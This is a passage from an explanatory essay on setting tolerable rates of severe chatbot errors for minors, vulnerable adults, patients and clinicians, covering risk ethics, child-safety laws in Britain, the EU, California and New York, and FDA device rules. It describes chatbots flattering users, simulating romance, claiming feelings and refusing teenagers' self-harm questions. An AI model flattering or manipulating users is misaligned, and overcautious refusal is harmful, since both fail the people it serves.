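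Lack of consent is a better argument for the ten. An adult who has read warnings about a chatbot and uses it anyway has, in a thin sense, accepted some of the risk. A thirteen-year-old or someone in the middle of a psychotic episode can't accept it in the same way. Yet consent can't be a requirement for every risk. Anyone who drives down a street endangers residents who never agreed to it, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson points out that human life would come to a standstill if ethics forbade this. In a passage quoted in *Gain-of-Function Research*, he argues that everyone has a presumptive right not to be exposed to risk, which society may override only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

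Hansson's condition makes the tolerance depend on what the system is for. The questions for ethical risk analysis that he wrote with Hermansson include a similar idea. *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors* lists the first question as how far the people exposed to a risk also benefit from it. A homework helper for children that occasionally errs might pass this test. A companion character that holds a lonely child's attention mainly for its operator's profit would be less likely to pass, even with the same error rate.

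A different argument, which can support a lower B for minors, is that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism, but they disagree about who is worse off. Some compare whole lives, which gives priority to protecting a child, since one who dies at fifteen has had very little life. Others compare people's chances of surviving the near future, which may put a frail patient of eighty-five ahead of the child. Żuradzki (2026), in *Future-oriented chance prioritarianism*, finds the second approach in the COVID-19 vaccine queues of early 2021. Most European countries put people with a higher risk of dying if infected nearer the front, though some governments defended this as a way to minimise deaths.

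The answer can also depend on which people within each group the operator compares. Żuradzki imagines two age groups of a million people each. The younger people have a 33.4% chance of infection and a 0.75% chance of dying if infected, so 2,505 of them would die. The older people have a 10% chance of infection and a 2.5% chance of dying if infected, so 2,500 would die. The younger group has a very slightly higher death rate across the whole population, but the older group has a much higher death rate among the infected.

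The same reversal can happen with a chatbot. If minors had 100 conversations a year and adults had 500, the difference in usage would cancel out the fivefold difference in h, and both groups would face the same yearly risk at the same error rate. But a minor who encountered a severe error would still be five times as likely to be harmed as an adult who did. An operator that gives priority to the worse off therefore has to specify whether it compares the groups' risk over a year or their risk once an error has reached them. Yearly risk seems more sensible for setting B, because the operator chooses its policy before anyone knows who will encounter an error.

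### A small group inside a large average

These views conflict most sharply when a vulnerable group is small, as in an example HSE gives from gas safety. Between 1994 and 1999, the average yearly risk of death from gas in Great Britain was 1 in 1.51 million, below the level HSE considers broadly acceptable. But some landlords skipped simple safety checks, which put their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. HSE responded with enforcement and publicity even though the average risk was low.

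Suppose 1% of the adults on the assistant's standard policy have a long-term illness, such as an eating disorder, that raises their harm probability to 0.05. If the other 99% have a harm probability of about 0.0005, the average is still 0.001, so an error rate of 2 in a million appears to meet the adults' tolerance. But each person with the illness has a yearly risk of 50 in a million, fifty times what the operator intended, and this group suffers half of the serious harm.

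Someone who counts only expected harm would protect this group if the operator could easily find its members, and would otherwise accept the result. A cap rules out the result either way. Giving priority to the worse off also favours stricter protection, whereas an argument from consent might justify the risk for those who understand it. To bring the group's risk under the adults' own B, the operator would need an error rate of 4 in 100 million. This is the same as the minors' rate, so a single protected policy could serve both groups, although all of the extra strictness here comes from h.

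Public opinion seems to favour the cap. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* describes studies in which people worried more about a vaccination programme when only 10% of the population was susceptible to dangerous side effects than when everyone was, even though about a thousand people would die either way. This shows how people feel, which could be a bias, but a person facing a concentrated risk has more to complain about than someone who shares a small risk with everyone else.

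A standard that protects nearly everyone is still not enough. *On why environmental justice must continue to guide public health research* points out that protecting 99% of Americans leaves almost 3.5 million people unprotected, and that the unprotected share can be substantially higher among children, pregnant women and other sensitive groups.

HSE addresses this by assessing the risk to several *hypothetical persons*, each representing a way of being exposed. For a nuclear plant, one might be a child who never leaves the nearest house, and another someone who eats as much of the affected local food as is plausible. An operator could do the same with a thirteen-year-old who talks to the chatbot every night and an adult with anorexia who often asks about diets. It would calculate r for each and check whether real users fall outside the profiles. Using separate profiles also accounts for heavy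 users, whom an average k conceals.

### Why the tolerance can't be zero

The formula gives an error rate of zero for children only if B is zero, and an operator could guarantee that only by having no conversations with minors. The operator also could never prove a rate of zero, because any finite number of successful tests is compatible with a small failure rate. Many people will still object to any figure above zero for children, and it is uncomfortable to write down in advance how many children a product may seriously harm.

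A ban can still make sense for a particular activity. HSE considers one when nobody can find a control they are confident would work, or when no control would satisfy public concern. It bans young people from working in lead smelting for the second reason. An operator could likewise decide not to offer romantic role-play to minors. The ban would reduce exposure, but the model might still occasionally engage in such role-play with a minor, so the operator would still need to set a tolerable rate for those failures.

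People who call for zero tolerance may be demanding that the operator investigate and repair every severe error it learns about. That demand is compatible with a positive B, which is a planning figure and doesn't excuse any individual harm. They may also fear that a limit will become a target. To prevent this, radiation protection also requires keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable, even when they are under the limit. In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed to drop that duty while leaving the dose limits unchanged (McDermott, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, 2026). The commission's chairman said the change would remove ambiguity without lowering safety standards. Pappas warned in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (2026) that people living near nuclear facilities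 could receive higher doses.

For a chatbot, the second duty seems worth having, even though it is ambiguous. If the operator of the invented assistant can halve severe errors among adults at little cost and without losing useful answers, it has no good reason to stop at a rate of 2 in a million.

A tiny risk per person can add up across many users. If a service with a billion adult users tolerates a one-in-a-million annual risk of serious harm to each, it could seriously harm a thousand people a year. HSE acknowledges that society may reject the total of many small risks. For major industrial sites, it separately considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if the chance of one is greater than 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE warns against applying that figure to very different hazards. But a faulty model update can reach every user on the same day, so an operator needs to limit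 total harm as well as each person's risk.

### When strictness causes harm

A stricter rule can also hurt people, though the people it hurts are harder to count. HSE advises regulators in its guidance to look for this harm. Banning one solvent, for instance, may increase use of a more dangerous one. A teenager whose questions about self-harm meet only refusals may turn to a less careful chatbot or to a forum that encourages self-harm. HSE also notes that electricity carries an annual risk of death of around one in a million and saves many more lives than it takes.

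Meeting the tolerance for minors would reduce severe errors from 1 in a million to 4 in 100 million, preventing 9.6 errors a month. If each error has a 0.005 probability of causing serious harm, that would prevent about 0.05 serious harms a month, or one every 21 months. But if the assistant prevents one serious harm in every million conversations with minors, as assumed earlier for vulnerable users, it prevents 10 a month. Stricter rules that eliminated just 0.5% of this benefit would cancel the gain.

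The result depends heavily on the inputs. With the more pessimistic figures from the earlier forecast, three errors per million and a 10% probability of harm, the same tolerance would prevent almost three serious harms a month. The rules could then reduce the benefit by up to 30% before doing more harm than good. An operator that has measured only its errors can't tell which case applies.

The formula does not require refusals. A model that asks the fasting teenager about her health and then answers carefully also lowers the error rate, and it may increase the benefit. ICRP similarly distinguishes optimising protection from minimising dose, because the best option weighs the harm against the resources available. It goes further for patients, setting no fixed dose limit because they are the ones who stand to gain. Medical device makers likewise weigh a device's remaining risks against its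 benefits to patients. An operator could accept a higher B for a seriously ill user on the same grounds, but it would need evidence that the system helps her.

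## What the law requires for children and other vulnerable users

The operator in the worked example chose its own tolerances. Laws in Britain, the European Union and several US states now limit what an operator can choose for children. They prescribe a process, fix default settings or ban particular features, but none of those discussed here sets a maximum rate of severe errors, so the operator still decides how many it will accept. The laws are stricter about how operators treat users whose age they don't know.

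| Law | When it applies | What it fixes | Users of unknown age |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Children's Code | Since 2021 | Process and defaults for personal data | Match certainty about age to risk, or protect everyone |
| California design code | In part, since April 3, 2026 | Defaults for personal data | Estimate age, or protect everyone |
| Adam's Law (California) | From January 1, 2027, mostly from July 1 | Process, defaults and behaviour to prevent | Determine age, or protect everyone |
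| S9051B (New York) | From January 1, 2027 | Banned features | Same bans as for minors |
| EU ban on exploiting vulnerabilities | Since February 2, 2025 | Banned practice | No duty to check age |
| EU rules for high-risk AI | Originally from August 2, 2026 | Process, with thresholds the provider chooses | No duty to check age |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 28 | Since February 2024 | Process and defaults for online platforms | Match age checks to risk |

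### Britain's Children's Code

An age-appropriate design code is a set of rules for online services that children use, including services intended for adults. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, produced the British version, usually called the Children's Code. The Data Protection Act requires the ICO to produce such a code, according to the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Age Appropriate Design Code 2020* (2020). The code, *Age appropriate design*, contains 15 standards.

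The code applies to services "likely to be accessed by children", meaning anyone under 18. An operator can't avoid it by excluding minors in its terms of service. Under the ICO's *'Likely to be accessed' by children*, the code covers a service for adults if a "significant number" of children use it, but "significant" only means more than a trivial number. The ICO sets no numerical threshold because services differ in size and risk.

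The ICO does give some invented examples. In one, a dating site has about two million monthly users, and market research finds that more than 50,000 are aged 15 to 17, so its operator concludes that the code applies. In another, a dating site for people over 50 has 200,000 monthly users, probably including fewer than 20 children, and its operator concludes that the code doesn't apply. Children make up about 2.5% of users in the first case and about 0.01% in the second, though the ICO warns against treating its figures as benchmarks. In the worked example, a tenth of the assistant's conversations are with minors, so the code would almost certainly apply to it.

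The third standard links protection to certainty about age. The ICO's *Age appropriate application* explains that an operator first assesses the risks to children from its use of their personal data, then considers how sure it is of its users' ages. If it isn't sure enough for the level of risk, it can reduce the risk, check ages more carefully or apply the code to everyone. Asking users to state their age may be enough when the risk is low. An operator that applies the code to everyone doesn't have to treat adults like children, and it should still use what it knows about users' ages. For example, it can show a privacy notice written for the user's stated age and offer versions for other ages.

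This is similar to setting an error tolerance, because the more harm a miss could do, the fewer misses an operator should accept. But the ICO doesn't give a percentage for an "appropriate" level of certainty, so an operator that wrongly treats 5% of its minors as adults has to justify that figure on its own.

The code also requires high-privacy settings by default. Since February 5, 2026, operators have had to take account of "children's higher protection matters" when they choose technical and organisational measures. According to *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online*, this brings principles such as high privacy by default into Britain's general data protection law. These duties all concern personal data, so a chatbot could keep a teenager's conversations private and still give her a dangerous fasting schedule.

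### California's design code and the courts

California's legislature unanimously passed a similar law, the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, in 2022. It requires businesses to estimate children's ages "with a reasonable level of certainty appropriate to the risks" of their data practices, or give every user the privacy protections meant for children.

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, sued before the act took effect. It argues mainly that the act violates the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to regulate speech. The act required businesses to assess and reduce the risk that children would see harmful material online, which NetChoice says forces websites to act as "roving online censors" for the state.

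In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, agreed that this requirement was probably unconstitutional and kept it on hold. The ACLU of Northern California welcomed the result in *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision to Block Content-Based Provisions*, but accepted that privacy rules that don't depend on content are often constitutional. It therefore objected to making companies judge speech, not to protecting children's data.

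A lower court blocked the whole act again in 2025. It reasoned that a business must examine its content to decide whether children are likely to use its service, so the act regulates speech. The Ninth Circuit rejected that reasoning in *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* on March 12, 2026, pointing out that the act can cover a business because its data show many child users, whatever it publishes. California had suggested ride-hailing apps and ticket sellers as examples.

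NetChoice had also brought a facial challenge, which is difficult to win because it attacks a law as a whole. NetChoice had to show how many of the law's applications were unconstitutional compared with the legitimate ones, but it had concentrated on companies that publish content and hadn't built a record on other companies. The requirement to estimate age survived for the same reason. A company could still challenge that requirement as it applies to its own service, because the court didn't find age estimation constitutional in every case.

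The judges kept the block on two other sets of rules, which restrict the use of children's data and *dark patterns*, or manipulative interface designs, because they found the wording too vague. One restriction, for instance, depends on whether a business has reason to know that a use of data is "materially detrimental" to a child's well-being. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, argues that California could fix the wording without giving up the substance of the rules. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* points to newer codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina that leave out the vague terms.

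The ruling took effect on April 3, 2026, according to *Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated* (Wiley, 2026). The duties to estimate age and set high-privacy defaults came into force, while the risk assessment requirement and the two vague sets of rules remained on hold. The case went back to the lower court. Holland & Knight (2026) warned that the law might go unenforced for some time, because California had agreed to a temporary pause when NetChoice previously renewed its challenge.

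### Adam's Law

California's newer law, SB 1119, covers what chatbots do in conversation as well as personal data. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents are suing OpenAI. Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill in 2025 because he thought it would effectively ban minors from using the technology. In a message quoted in the California Legislature's *AB 1064*, he said the state couldn't prepare young people for a world full of AI by keeping them away from it.

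The law covers "companion chatbots", which it defines by what a system can do, not by how its operator markets it. A chatbot qualifies if it gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, conclude that this definition will probably include some general-purpose chatbots.

An operator must either determine every user's age or apply the children's protections to everyone. For apps, it relies first on an age range sent by the phone's operating system. If that doesn't work, as may happen in a web browser, it must have "reasonably determined that the user is not a minor". This standard comes from SB 976, California's law against addictive social media feeds. A judge refused to block the law in August 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). Under the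 law's draft regulations, a user's own statement of age is not enough.

Protecting everyone would be expensive for most operators. The full statute, available in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires these default settings for children:

- no memory of earlier conversations, with some flexibility for users aged 16 and 17
- no push notifications
- at most one hour in a single session
- at most two hours a day across the operator's companion chatbots

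Only a parent with a linked account can change the settings for a child. If the operator gives everyone the protections for children, the same defaults apply to an adult until the operator has "actual knowledge" that she isn't a child. If the assistant in the worked example checked no ages, these limits would apply to all of its 90 million monthly conversations with adults, at least in California. An operator can also exclude children altogether, and then it only has to check ages and publish a description of how it does so.

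An operator that allows children to use its chatbots must assess the risks before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. The assessment covers physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination. For each harm, it must summarise the results of any evaluation, describe the methods and cite the public benchmarks the operator consulted. If the operator used only public benchmarks, it must justify that choice. The operator must then take measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks it found.

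The assistant's operator could state in this assessment that it tolerates up to 4 severe errors per 100 million conversations with minors. But the statute doesn't require a rate, so a competitor could describe its tests and mitigations without saying how often its chatbot fails.

The law also requires a crisis protocol. The chatbot must promptly refer a child to a suicide hotline or a similar service. If the operator decides a threat of suicide or self-harm is credible and imminent, it must notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. It may notify the parent only if doing so wouldn't put the child at risk of serious harm. The operator has to decide how much evidence makes a threat credible, and that decision sets the balance between missed emergencies and needless alerts.

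The operator must also take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 listed kinds of behaviour, including encouraging disordered eating, simulating romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, excessive flattery and discouraging a child from telling an adult about a health concern. The chatbot may not try to diagnose or treat a child unless it is a regulated medical device. Because the duty is to take reasonable measures, one failure probably doesn't prove a violation. A thousand similar failures might show that the measures weren't reasonable, but the law doesn't specify how many failures would be enough.

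An operator needs its first independent audit by January 1, 2029, or before it first makes a companion chatbot public if that is later, and another every two years. It also needs one before releasing a substantial change that its own assessment shows would increase the risk to children. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The auditor reports whether the operator has set up and followed policies that comply with the law, and describes how it tested its mitigations. Two operators could therefore both pass even if one tolerates more errors than the other.

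Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. The maximum penalty would be $50,000 a month if all ten of the assistant's monthly severe errors with minors happened in California, each affected a different child, and a court treated each as a negligent violation. A large company could easily pay that. Lawsuits may be a stronger deterrent, because a child who suffers actual harm from certain violations can sue for damages.

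The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and on that day it removes the protections for known minors in SB 243, California's first chatbot law. Those protections include a reminder every three hours to take a break and measures against sexually explicit content. Most of the replacements don't start until July 1, so for six months children will have the old safeguards only if operators keep them voluntarily or other laws require them.

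### New York's list of unsafe features

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026, relies almost entirely on bans. It defines 12 "unsafe AI companion features" that operators may not provide to minors. Some concern dangerous content, such as replies that promote or facilitate suicide, disordered eating or drug abuse. Others concern the relationship between chatbot and user. The chatbot may not suggest that it is human or has feelings, imply a personal relationship, give personal opinions, flatter the user or encourage secrecy.

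An operator can offer these features to a user only if it doesn't know the user to be a minor and has used approved methods to check. It must therefore treat a user whose age hasn't been checked as a minor. Until the state issues detailed rules, an operator may accept a user's word that she is under 18, but not that she is an adult. It must offer more than one way to prove age, including at least one that doesn't require government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the operator.

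The law appears to allow no errors, since a feature counts as unsafe if it produces a forbidden output "at any point" in an interaction. But the definition refers to "design features", and an operator could argue that one strange reply in a million conversations is a malfunction rather than a feature. The attorney general could answer that "at any point" covers it. The maximum penalty is $25,000 per violation, so if all ten of the assistant's monthly errors with minors happened in New York and each counted as a violation, the operator could owe $250,000 a month. The operator still needs to set a tolerable failure rate, as it would under any ban.

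Some of the bans could also interfere with good care. One forbids the chatbot to use information about a minor's health or personal life that the minor shared more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. This appears to cover OpenAI's safety summaries, the notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to another. If a girl said on Monday that she wanted to die, the chatbot might not be allowed to consider this on Tuesday. California's default limit on memory avoids the problem by exempting information needed to keep a child safe.

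New York also bans unprompted questions about a user's emotions that go beyond a direct response to what the user wrote. If the teenager who wants to fast asks only for a schedule, a chatbot that asks how she feels about eating may break the rule. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, said more generally in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) that it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The attorney general can issue regulations, which could settle some of these questions.

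Business groups also object to how many products the law covers. The Business Council of New York State argued in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version would have covered tutoring tools and coding assistants, which it said don't pose the dangers of companion chatbots. The final law exempts customer service and research or technical tools if they can't discuss anything else. A narrow coding assistant may qualify for the exemption, but a tutor that chats about a pupil's day probably won't.

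### Europe's rules and vulnerable adults

Age-based laws don't protect vulnerable adults such as Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29. But California requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain and publish a protocol for referring users of any age who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

The EU's AI Act goes further in principle. Article 5 bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies even if the provider didn't intend the distortion. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

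The ban fits a companion app that exploits a lonely child's attachment to sell her subscriptions. It fits rare mistakes less well, because a chatbot that occasionally gives a teenager a bad diet plan isn't obviously exploiting her age. The ban may also not cover temporary vulnerability, because the act takes its definition of disability from another EU law, which refers to long-term impairments. A chronic mental illness may count, but a few weeks of acute distress after a bereavement may not.

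Under Article 9, providers of AI systems that the act classes as high-risk must consider whether their systems are likely to harm under-18s and, where appropriate, other vulnerable groups. They must reduce the remaining risk to a level they judge acceptable, and test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they have defined in advance. This comes close to requiring a written tolerance for errors, but the provider chooses the number, and the act doesn't require a separate number for each audience.

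These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as grading students, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The dates matter less to operators of general chatbots, which usually aren't high-risk unless the operator intends them for one of the listed uses. These operators could still follow Article 9's method voluntarily.

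Article 28 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, requires online platforms accessible to minors to provide a high level of privacy, safety and security. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 recommend that platforms make minors' accounts private by default, use age checks that match the risk, and not switch on chatbots automatically for minors. Under the guidelines, a user's own statement of age is not an adequate check. But the act defines an online platform as a service that spreads its users' material to the public, so Article 28 covers a chatbot inside a social network but may not cover a stand-alone chatbot with only private conversations.

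### The dispute over these laws

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, opposes age checks for all users, content restrictions and time limits set by law. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, accepts that recent suicides show a need for regulation but argues that legislators are copying rules that failed on social media. Ambrose proposes that parents switch on a "child flag" once on each device. Apps would have to check for the flag before showing age-restricted content, and other users would not have to prove their age.

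This would spare adults most of the burden, and Adam's Law already uses something similar in its age signals. But Ambrose's system would treat users who send no signal as adults, while Adam's Law requires the operator to find out their age or protect them. If parents set the flag for 60% of minors' conversations with the assistant, the other 4 million a month would still get the standard policy. Those conversations would probably involve many children whose parents rarely check what they do online, and these children have the fewest people to catch a mistake.

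The civil liberties objection is about speech and privacy. NetChoice argues that California's design code creates serious cybersecurity risks for families, and an age check that collects documents or face scans does create data that someone could steal. New York's limits on how operators keep and use such data reduce this risk but don't remove it. Adam's Law may also face the argument that defeated part of the design code, because it too requires companies to assess harms that can come from words. But a chatbot's operator assesses the output of its own product, while the design code required businesses to judge material on their services, much of it written by other people. The Ninth Circuit's ruling doesn't settle whether that difference is enough for Adam's Law to survive the argument.

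Sponsors of the laws reply that companies had their chance to protect children voluntarily. In the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, Adam Raine's parents said that companies had released companion chatbots to children with "vastly inadequate protections". Senator Steve Padilla said the state was trying to avoid repeating the "social media disaster". The sponsors also say the operating system's age signal helps protect privacy. In New York, Senator Kristen Gonzalez said her bill puts "real guardrails on how chatbots talk to children" (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

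The sponsors' case is strongest for default settings, because a safeguard that parents must find and switch on will miss many children. It is weaker for the longer lists of forbidden behaviour. A ban on encouraging self-harm targets a severe error, but a ban on flattery or personal opinions also blocks many harmless replies. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026), an analysis of a companion bill to Adam's Law, acknowledged that chatbots can support learning and ease loneliness. Users might lose some of those benefits if a cautious operator makes its chatbot cold. Twelve states had passed chatbot safety laws by July 2026, according to LaCasse. Differences between states could add to this loss, since the simplest way to comply everywhere is to apply the strictest rule to every user.

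Time limits are harder to judge. Ambrose rejects the idea that chatbots are addictive, but OpenAI has found that safeguards may weaken as a conversation grows, which can give operators another reason to limit long sessions. A daily limit also reduces a heavy user's exposure. But the two-hour limit in Adam's Law applies separately to each operator's chatbots, so she could reach it and then open another company's app.

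## Error tolerance in tools for patients and clinicians

US medical device law distinguishes between users by profession. A program that advises a nurse may not count as a medical device, while a program that gives the same advice to her patient counts as one.

Congress created this distinction in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, interprets it in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that it last revised on January 29, 2026. Under the act, software that supports medical decisions is not a device if it meets all four of these conditions:

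- It does not process medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or sensors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health care professional, or gives her recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- It enables her to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them when she decides about a patient.

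A "professional" is anyone licensed, registered or certified to provide care, including pharmacists and clinical social workers. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their caregivers can't meet the last two conditions, so FDA treats it as a device. It can still be sold legally, but the maker may need FDA's clearance or approval first. FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules for some software it considers low-risk.

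FDA recommends that developers satisfy the condition about independent review by explaining in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it relies on and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also alert the clinician when patient information is missing. Software for urgent decisions can't meet the condition, because the clinician wouldn't have time to check it. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack can therefore avoid active regulation, while one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours can't.

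FDA's 2022 guidance drew complaints that it imposed unnecessary conditions and held back innovation, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Under the 2026 version, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a clinician a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The National Law Review pointed out that FDA has not explained how it will judge when only one option is appropriate. A single recommendation also gives the clinician no alternatives to compare it with.

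The exemption rests on the assumption that a clinician who can check a recommendation will usually notice when it is wrong. But the developer only has to give clinicians the means to check. FDA says some developers may need to test whether their design does this, but it doesn't set a minimum share of errors that clinicians must catch.

### How often clinicians catch the mistake

The FDA warns about *automation bias*, people's tendency to rely too much on suggestions from automated systems. A clinician may follow wrong advice, or she may fail to act because the software didn't prompt her.

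In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system, some of which the researchers had made wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. Some of these mistakes would have happened without the wrong suggestions, but such a large drop is hard to explain unless the radiologists were deferring to them.

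Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing FDA's remedy in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure and asked for the cause. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points. When the clinicians also saw which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model, their accuracy still fell by about 9 points, and the difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

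Both experiments used image-analysis software, which FDA regulates as a device whoever uses it. A clinician may find a written argument that cites a guideline easier to check than a highlighted patch on an X-ray. The explanations in the second experiment were also much less detailed than FDA recommends. But participants in such experiments often see wrong advice. A doctor whose software has been right 10,000 times in a row has less reason to check the next answer, so review may work worst against the rare errors an operator most needs it to catch.

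Clinicians probably still catch more errors than patients do, given how members of the public fared in the Oxford study. But an operator that assumes clinicians will catch nine errors in ten needs evidence from its own tool.

### Working through the risk step by step

Medical device makers usually organise this reasoning with ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks. It defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of a harm. The manufacturer first describes the intended use, the intended users and any misuse it can reasonably foresee. It then lists *hazards*, or potential sources of harm, and describes a sequence of events through which each one could reach a person.

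Suppose the operator of the invented assistant offers it to rheumatology clinics and directly to patients. People with rheumatoid arthritis often take the drug methotrexate once a week, and taking the same dose every day can kill them. One hazard is therefore an answer that says "daily" instead of "weekly". The table shows this hazard for each audience, again with invented figures.

| Entry | Clinician asks | Patient asks |
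|---|---|---|
| Hazard | "Daily" instead of "weekly" | The same |
| Sequence of events | Clinician copies the error into a prescription, pharmacist fills it, patient takes the tablets | Patient takes tablets she already has at home |
| Severity | Death or serious injury | The same |
| Chance of the wrong answer | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| User misses the error and acts on it | 10% | 60% |
| Nobody else stops it | 10% | 90% |
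| The daily dose causes serious harm | 30% | 30% |
| Probability of serious harm per answer | 3 in 100 million | 1.6 in 1 million |
| Highest acceptable probability | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |

The assistant makes the same mistake equally often for clinicians and patients, and the mistake is equally severe. But it leads to harm 0.3% of the time when a clinician asks and about 16% of the time when a patient does, so the risk per answer is 54 times higher for patients. The risk is acceptable for clinicians but about 16 times too high for patients.

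The operator chooses the acceptable probability in the table. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk in advance, but it doesn't prescribe a number. The EU's rule for high-risk AI also leaves the threshold to the provider.

If a risk is too high, the manufacturer has to look for ways to reduce it, first by making the design itself safer, then by adding protective measures, and only then by relying on warnings or training. A line telling the patient to check with her pharmacist is a warning, so it works only if she reads it and complies. A fixed rule that blocks any answer recommending daily methotrexate works even if she does neither. If the rule stopped 95% of the wrong answers, her *residual risk*, the risk left after the controls, would be about 8 in 100 million, which is just within the limit.

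The manufacturer must also check whether a risk control creates new risks. For example, a rule that blocks daily methotrexate doses could block a correct answer for some cancer patients, who take the drug daily for a few days at a time. If a residual risk is too high and cannot practicably be reduced further, the manufacturer may weigh it against the medical benefits. It then judges all the device's residual risks together, since a product with 200 individually acceptable hazards may still be too dangerous. After release, it must collect information from actual use and revise its risk estimates.

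The result for the clinic depends heavily on the assumption that clinicians miss only 10% of the errors. Wrong suggestions led even the most experienced radiologists to a wrong rating about 55% of the time. If clinicians missed that share of the errors, the probability of harm would rise to about 1.7 in 10 million and exceed the limit. The pharmacist might also catch fewer errors than assumed if her pharmacy used software built on the same model. The software might repeat the mistake, and she and the clinician could both miss it for the same reason.

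### Too little urgency and too much

A risk assessment for a tool that tells patients how soon to seek care needs separate entries for *under-triage*, which means recommending less urgency than the patient needs, and *over-triage*, which means recommending more. The study of ChatGPT Health by Ramaswamy and colleagues found many errors of both kinds.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and *Nature Medicine* published the study on February 23. Mount Sinai, the researchers' own institution, announced it in *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) as the first independent safety evaluation of the tool. Clinicians wrote 60 cases across 21 areas of medicine. The researchers presented each case under 16 conditions, producing 960 responses, and compared these with the urgency levels that three physicians had assigned independently.

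*Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a summary from the American Academy of Family Physicians, reports that ChatGPT Health did well on cases of moderate urgency. But it under-triaged 52% of the emergencies and over-triaged 65% of the non-urgent cases. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions but failed on some less obvious dangers. It told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, or impending respiratory failure to see someone within 24 to 48 hours, according to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that messages directing people to crisis support also appeared inconsistently when users expressed suicidal thoughts.

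Critics have mainly objected to the test's format, which may account for part of the 52%. The sample is also less informative than its size suggests, because the 960 responses cover only 60 medical problems, each presented 16 times, and only some of those were emergencies. The study is good evidence that the tool can miss serious emergencies, but it gives a poor estimate of how often this happens with real users.

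Isaac Kohane, a biomedical informatics researcher at Harvard, said that language models are "least safe at the clinical extremes" (TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* (2026)). A single limit on total triage errors would conceal this. Suppose that in 10,000 conversations, 100 people have emergencies, 5,000 have non-urgent problems and the tool advises everyone else correctly. At the study's rates, it would miss 52 emergencies and send 3,250 people to care sooner than necessary, a total of 3,302 errors. If the operator made the tool much less cautious, so that it over-triaged only 30% of the non-urgent cases but missed every emergency, the total would fall by about half, to 1,600, even though the additional missed emergencies could kill people.

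Limiting only under-triage doesn't work either, because a tool that sent every caller to the emergency department would pass. The operator therefore needs one limit on the share of emergencies the tool misses and another on the share of non-urgent cases it escalates. The limit on missed emergencies should be much stricter, since a patient can die from one, while a needless visit usually wastes time and money.

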